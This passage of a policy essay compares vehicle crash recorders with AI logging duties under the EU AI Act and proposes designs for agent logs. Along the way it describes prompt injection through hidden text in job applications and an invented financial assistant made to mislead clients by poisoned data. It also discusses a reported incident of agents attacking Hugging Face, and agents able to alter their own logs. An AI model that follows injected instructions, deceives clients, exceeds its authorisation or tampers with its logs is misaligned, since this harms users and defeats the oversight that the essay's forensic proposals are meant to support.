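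A DSSAD entry records only that an event happened. The regulation doesn't require a record of the objects the system detected or the path it planned. In a case like Benavides, a similar log could have shown whether Autopilot was on and whether McGee had overridden it, but not why the software planned a path through a parked vehicle. Regulation 157 would not have applied to that car, because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system.

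The US isn't a party to the 1958 agreement under which the UN issued both regulations, but it takes part in a separate system of global technical regulations. Fischer notes that NHTSA helped shape one on automated driving in 2026. A country that votes for such a regulation has to consider adopting it, but doesn't have to make it law.

Two engineering standards could also give a US rule a starting point. SAE J3197 describes a data logger for automated driving systems, meant to supplement the EDR, with a minimum set of data elements and a common format for recording events. IEEE 1616.1, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a standard for DSSADs. Both are voluntary, so manufacturers can keep their own formats. In its comments on the 20-second rule, Bosch named J3197 and the UN's DSSAD as options, but NHTSA did not adopt either.

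### Recording and reporting

The US has so far done more to get automated driving crashes reported to regulators than to ensure that vehicles record evidence of them. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance, which controls both steering and speed. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

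The order helps NHTSA find crashes to investigate, including some that would never trigger an EDR. It doesn't require a car to have a recorder or to save its sensor data, and a company can report only what it knows. If the order had existed in 2019, Tesla might have had to report the Key Largo crash, but a report could have met the requirements without the collision snapshot. NHTSA could have asked for more, but it would have needed to know what to ask for, and Tesla would have needed to find the data.

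The order remained in force after the change of administration in 2025. Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework* reported that the agency would keep the order but remove some requirements it considered unnecessary. The law firm Sidley noted that the Department of Transportation's spring 2025 agenda still included a proposal to turn most of the order into a regulation. In September 2026 the department published a national strategy for automated vehicles, and Fischer concluded that crash reporting remained fully in force.

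Congress is considering a broader law, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case before selling an ADS or a vehicle that has one. A safety case sets out the evidence and arguments that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. It would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, and how the system responds to potential crashes. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue the safety case rule and could ask to see any manufacturer's safety case.

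The bill would also create a national repository for automated vehicle data. This could make companies easier to compare, but it can't supply data that nobody recorded. The safety case has a similar limitation. It explains before a crash why the system should work, and its required contents don't include a crash recorder or a minimum set of data to save.

A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to the legislative tracker CongressDocket. In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it as in committee.

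### NHTSA's planned driving standards

NHTSA is also working on its first performance standards for automated driving. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the standards would identify the "behavioral competencies" a vehicle needs and set tests for them. Claims Journal, which republished the interview in July 2026, reported that officials hoped to finish before the end of President Trump's term. But Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, reported in September that the agency was still preparing an advance notice, an early request for comments that comes before a proposed rule.

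These standards could prevent crashes, which would be better than recording them well. But a car can pass every test and still crash in a situation the tests didn't include, and investigators would then need to know what the software detected and decided. The published plans focus on how vehicles should drive and don't specify whether the standards will require vehicles to keep that information.

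NHTSA is researching independent "ground-truth" trip recorders, which would help it assess automated vehicles on real roads. The three new rulemakings in its report to Congress cover lighting, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and the gear shift interlock, not trip recorders.

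## AI record-keeping duties and how far the car rules are a precedent

Robotics researchers have borrowed from crash recorders more openly than AI lawmakers have. The clearest link between car recorders and AI logs is a proposal for robots that work among people, such as care robots.

### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for what it calls the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It also mentions car EDRs, but cites IEEE 1616, an engineering standard for vehicle recorders, rather than Part 563.

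The ethical black box stores time-stamped sensor readings, the commands the robot sends to its motors, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. It records without needing a trigger, so it can also capture near misses. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so a robot that keeps running after an accident will eventually erase the evidence.

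Part 563 lets manufacturers choose whether to save most readings, and the draft is even more permissive. It makes every field in an operational record optional except basics such as the time and a checksum, so a record can leave out the robot's decision and the reason for it.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, illustrates the recorder's purpose with an imagined accident. An elderly woman collapses at home, and her care robot wanders around aimlessly instead of calling for help. Investigators would ask what happened, why, and how to stop it happening again. Sensor records could show whether the robot detected the fall, and decision records could show whether it tried to call anyone. Without these records, the family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill.

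The paper also describes how aviation reserves information from major accident investigations for improving safety, so nobody may use it to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Car recorder data lacks this protection. If AI logs follow the car model, the companies that design them will have a reason to record less, because they will know that the logs may be used against them.

### Logging by design

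*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), written for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposes a broader duty. Producers would have to build in logging where the information is typically essential for establishing whether a technology's risk caused the harm. Logging would also have to be proportionate, given the size of the risk, the cost of logging and its effect on other people's rights. A self-driving car would need a log, but a talking doll would not because its log would have to include a child's conversations.

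The group doesn't mention EDRs when it discusses logging, although its main example is a car. It proposes a sanction that Part 563 lacks. If there is no log, or the victim can't get reasonable access to it, the court should presume that the missing information would have supported the victim's case, unless the defendant proves otherwise. The owner of a car that never had a log could then recover the damages from its producer. In Benavides, a presumption like this would have given Tesla a strong reason to find the collision snapshot. The AI Act requires logging but doesn't include the presumption.

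More recent proposals concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and databases. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses the term "black box" "in the event-recorder sense", and *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a black-box recorder for agents. Both refer to black boxes in general rather than car crash recorders specifically. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't mention crash recorders either, so Part 563 is a precedent only in the sense that it addressed a similar problem earlier.

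### What the AI Act requires

The central duty is in Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to monitor it after sale. Finally, they must help the deployer, which uses the system professionally, to monitor its operation.

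Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 21 lets national authorities demand access to a provider's logs through a reasoned request.

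A draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, fills in some of the detail. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't occur, so a care robot's failure to call for help would count. If harm would be irreversible, providers must keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its source, which could take much longer than six months.

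The draft defines traceability more narrowly than an accident investigator would want. Logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose, but a system can meet both conditions and still harm someone. The definition also leaves out the injured person, who may have the strongest reason to want the log.

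The draft refers to an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was also still in draft when the German engineering association VDE summarised it in *EU AI Act* (2025). According to that summary, the standard calls for timestamps, component identifiers, and details of errors, failed operations and attempts at recovery. It offers a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed format. That flexibility makes sense for software as varied as exam graders and medical devices, but investigators may have to learn a new format for every provider, a problem Part 563 solved for cars.

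### Dates and the exclusion of cars

These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July 2026, postponed them, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

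The law firm Cooley attributes the longer delay mainly to late technical standards. CEN opened its logging draft for comment on 28 May 2026 and forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, which would leave providers about six months to apply the final version. A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

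Cars mostly fall outside these rules because Article 2(2) leaves products in Section B of the Act's Annex I, including road vehicles, mainly to their own approval laws. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery into Section B, and Article 12 is not among the few provisions that Cuatrecasas lists as still applying directly. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but for now an automated car's records depend on requirements such as the DSSAD.

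### The two regimes compared

| | US car rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to record | None; Part 563 applies only if the manufacturer fits an EDR | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Trigger | Speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or air bag deployment | No fixed trigger; the provider identifies relevant events |
| Fields | 15 required, with a common format | No general list; four items for remote biometric identification |
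| Period covered | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20, plus the impact | Lifetime of the system |
| Length kept | Locked after air bag deployment; otherwise until a new event replaces it | At least six months |
| Survival and tampering | Must survive standard crash tests; no encrypted lock | No specific test in Article 12; the draft standard has a clause on log protection |
| Retrieval tool | On sale within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale | None required; instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret logs |
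| Owner | Vehicle's owner or lessee | No ownership rule; duties depend on who controls the logs |
| Access | Owner's consent, a court or another exception | Authorities on request; no general right for injured people |

The AI Act has stronger rules on whether to record and for how long, while Part 563 specifies more precisely what a record must contain and ensures that someone other than the manufacturer can read it.

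### An agent that deletes the wrong records

Suppose a recruitment agency uses an AI agent to sort job applications for a client. On Monday an employee tells the agent to remove duplicates. By Thursday it has deleted 300 genuine applications, and the client notices three weeks later.

The AI Act would probably require a log for an AI agent that filters job applications. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act classes such systems as high-risk. Article 12, which requires logging for high-risk systems, probably wouldn't apply to an agent that handles an accountant's invoices, although a client might lose just as much if the agent deleted them.

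A recorder built like an EDR would be useless here because there was no collision to trigger it. Even if the complaint triggered it, its buffer would have to be about 100,000 times the new 20-second requirement to reach back to the first deletion, 24 days earlier.

Under the AI Act, the logs should still exist after 24 days, but they may not show why the agent deleted the applications. A list of deletions would look the same whether the employee's instruction was vague, one of the applications contained hidden text telling the agent to delete competing applications (an attack called prompt injection), or the supplier of the underlying language model had updated it over the weekend.

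*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes records that could tell the possible causes apart. An activity log would include the user's prompts, outside material the agent read, the model's written reasoning, and every action and response. The paper also calls for separate records from the surrounding software, such as filters, and for the exact version of the model and system. With these records, an investigator could read the employee's instruction, search the applications for hidden text and check whether the model had changed. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require any of these fields for a recruitment agent.

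### Harm without a crash

AI harm often has no physical trigger. For example, no threshold separates a wrongful deletion from a rightful one. This is the most obvious objection to the analogy, but a trigger is mainly a way to conserve memory, and the AI Act doesn't depend on one. A system can log every deletion as it happens, whether or not anyone yet knows it was a mistake.

AI logging duties work only if companies can afford to keep the logs and are allowed to. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that extensive logging means weighing its value to investigators against storage costs and data protection, and that nobody has yet studied these trade-offs in depth. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They also suggest keeping logs longer for agents with riskier tasks or tools, such as access to a user's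 accounts.

Part 563's lock on recorded data after an air bag deployment is the feature worth copying here. For an AI system, a complaint or a sudden rise in deletions could trigger a similar lock on existing logs, even weeks after the first error. The lock would not help if nobody noticed the harm until the logs had expired, so the draft standard is right to base the retention period on how long irreversible harm takes to discover.

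### Records that don't explain the decision

Even a complete log of inputs and outputs may not show why a model acted as it did. A model's written reasoning can help, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. Rerunning the same input may not show why either, because models can respond differently each time.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an investigation depends first on what the investigator can access. In their invented example, an AI assistant at a financial firm spends several weeks steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider can examine its training data and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has prompts and records of the assistant's actions, which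 support a finding with medium confidence. The regulator starts with little more than reported outputs and learns that the provider has since updated the model, so the regulator's confidence is low.

Some of the best evidence is also the full text a model receives before it acts, including any documents it has retrieved, but this usually disappears after the request unless someone logs it. Training data lasts much longer but usually stays with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an action and the exact model, settings and retrieved material behind it. A DSSAD must already identify its software version, so the basic idea isn't new, but an AI agent can depend on several components that different companies update separately.

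The best reply to the objection is that crash recorders don't fully explain crashes either. An EDR can show that a driver pressed the accelerator but not why, and investigators still find it useful because it rules out other explanations. An AI log can do the same. In the recruitment case, the text of the applications could rule out an attack through hidden instructions, even if nobody could say exactly how the model decided that two people were duplicates.

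### Other people's data

Part 563 reduced privacy risks by covering a few seconds of technical readings and leaving out audio and video. AI logs are harder to limit in this way. The recruitment agent's log might contain hundreds of CVs, and removing their text could also remove the hidden instruction that caused the deletions.

Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting logs in ordinary incident reports while keeping complete versions for investigators. This is a sensible compromise, but somebody still has to hold the sensitive copy. They also found that OpenAI and Anthropic offered some customers agreements under which the companies stored no data by default. Such agreements protect privacy well, but an investigator would have only the records the customer kept. The expert group's doll example shows that it is sometimes better not to log at all, though that argument is much weaker for a system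 that helps decide who gets a job.

### Who controls the log

The Driver Privacy Act could give EDR data to a vehicle's owner because a vehicle usually has one obvious owner. The recruitment agent has a provider, a deployer, a model developer and a client, and its log describes applicants who never chose to use it. If the agency owned the log, it could withhold evidence of its own mistake, while ownership by the provider would leave the client in much the same position as the plaintiffs in Benavides.

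The AI Act avoids the question of ownership by giving duties to whoever controls the logs. This is more practical, but the six-month duty wouldn't apply to the model developer's copy if the developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Under a 30-day policy, the developer would delete its records of the first deletions six days after the client complained.

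Punzi and colleagues describe a related problem that arises before anything goes wrong. A company that builds a recruitment system on another company's model must comply with the Act, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that it does.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging system, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever coordinates several agents keep their records consistent. This division is clear and useful, but it doesn't give the client access to the logs. The expert group's presumption would help the client more, because a company that withheld its log would risk losing the case.

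### Agents that can alter their logs

An AI agent may have permission to change the files that record its actions, whereas a driver can't normally edit the air bag module while driving. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* cites a 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The paper concludes that evidence shouldn't rest only on records the agents can influence.

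The ethical black box's one-way data flow is part of the solution. Its checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone able to rewrite a record could calculate a new checksum to match. A stronger design gives each entry a cryptographic fingerprint that also depends on the previous entry, and stores copies of the fingerprints where the agent can't reach them. Changing an old entry would then cause a mismatch with every later fingerprint.

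*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a second source of evidence. The agent writes its own account of an investigation into a computer fault, while three separate programs capture its tool calls, commands and file changes. Another process scores how closely the two versions match. In the recruitment case, the independent record could reveal deletions that the agent had left out of its own log. It couldn't provide the same check on the agent's stated reasons, because the programs capture only what the agent did.
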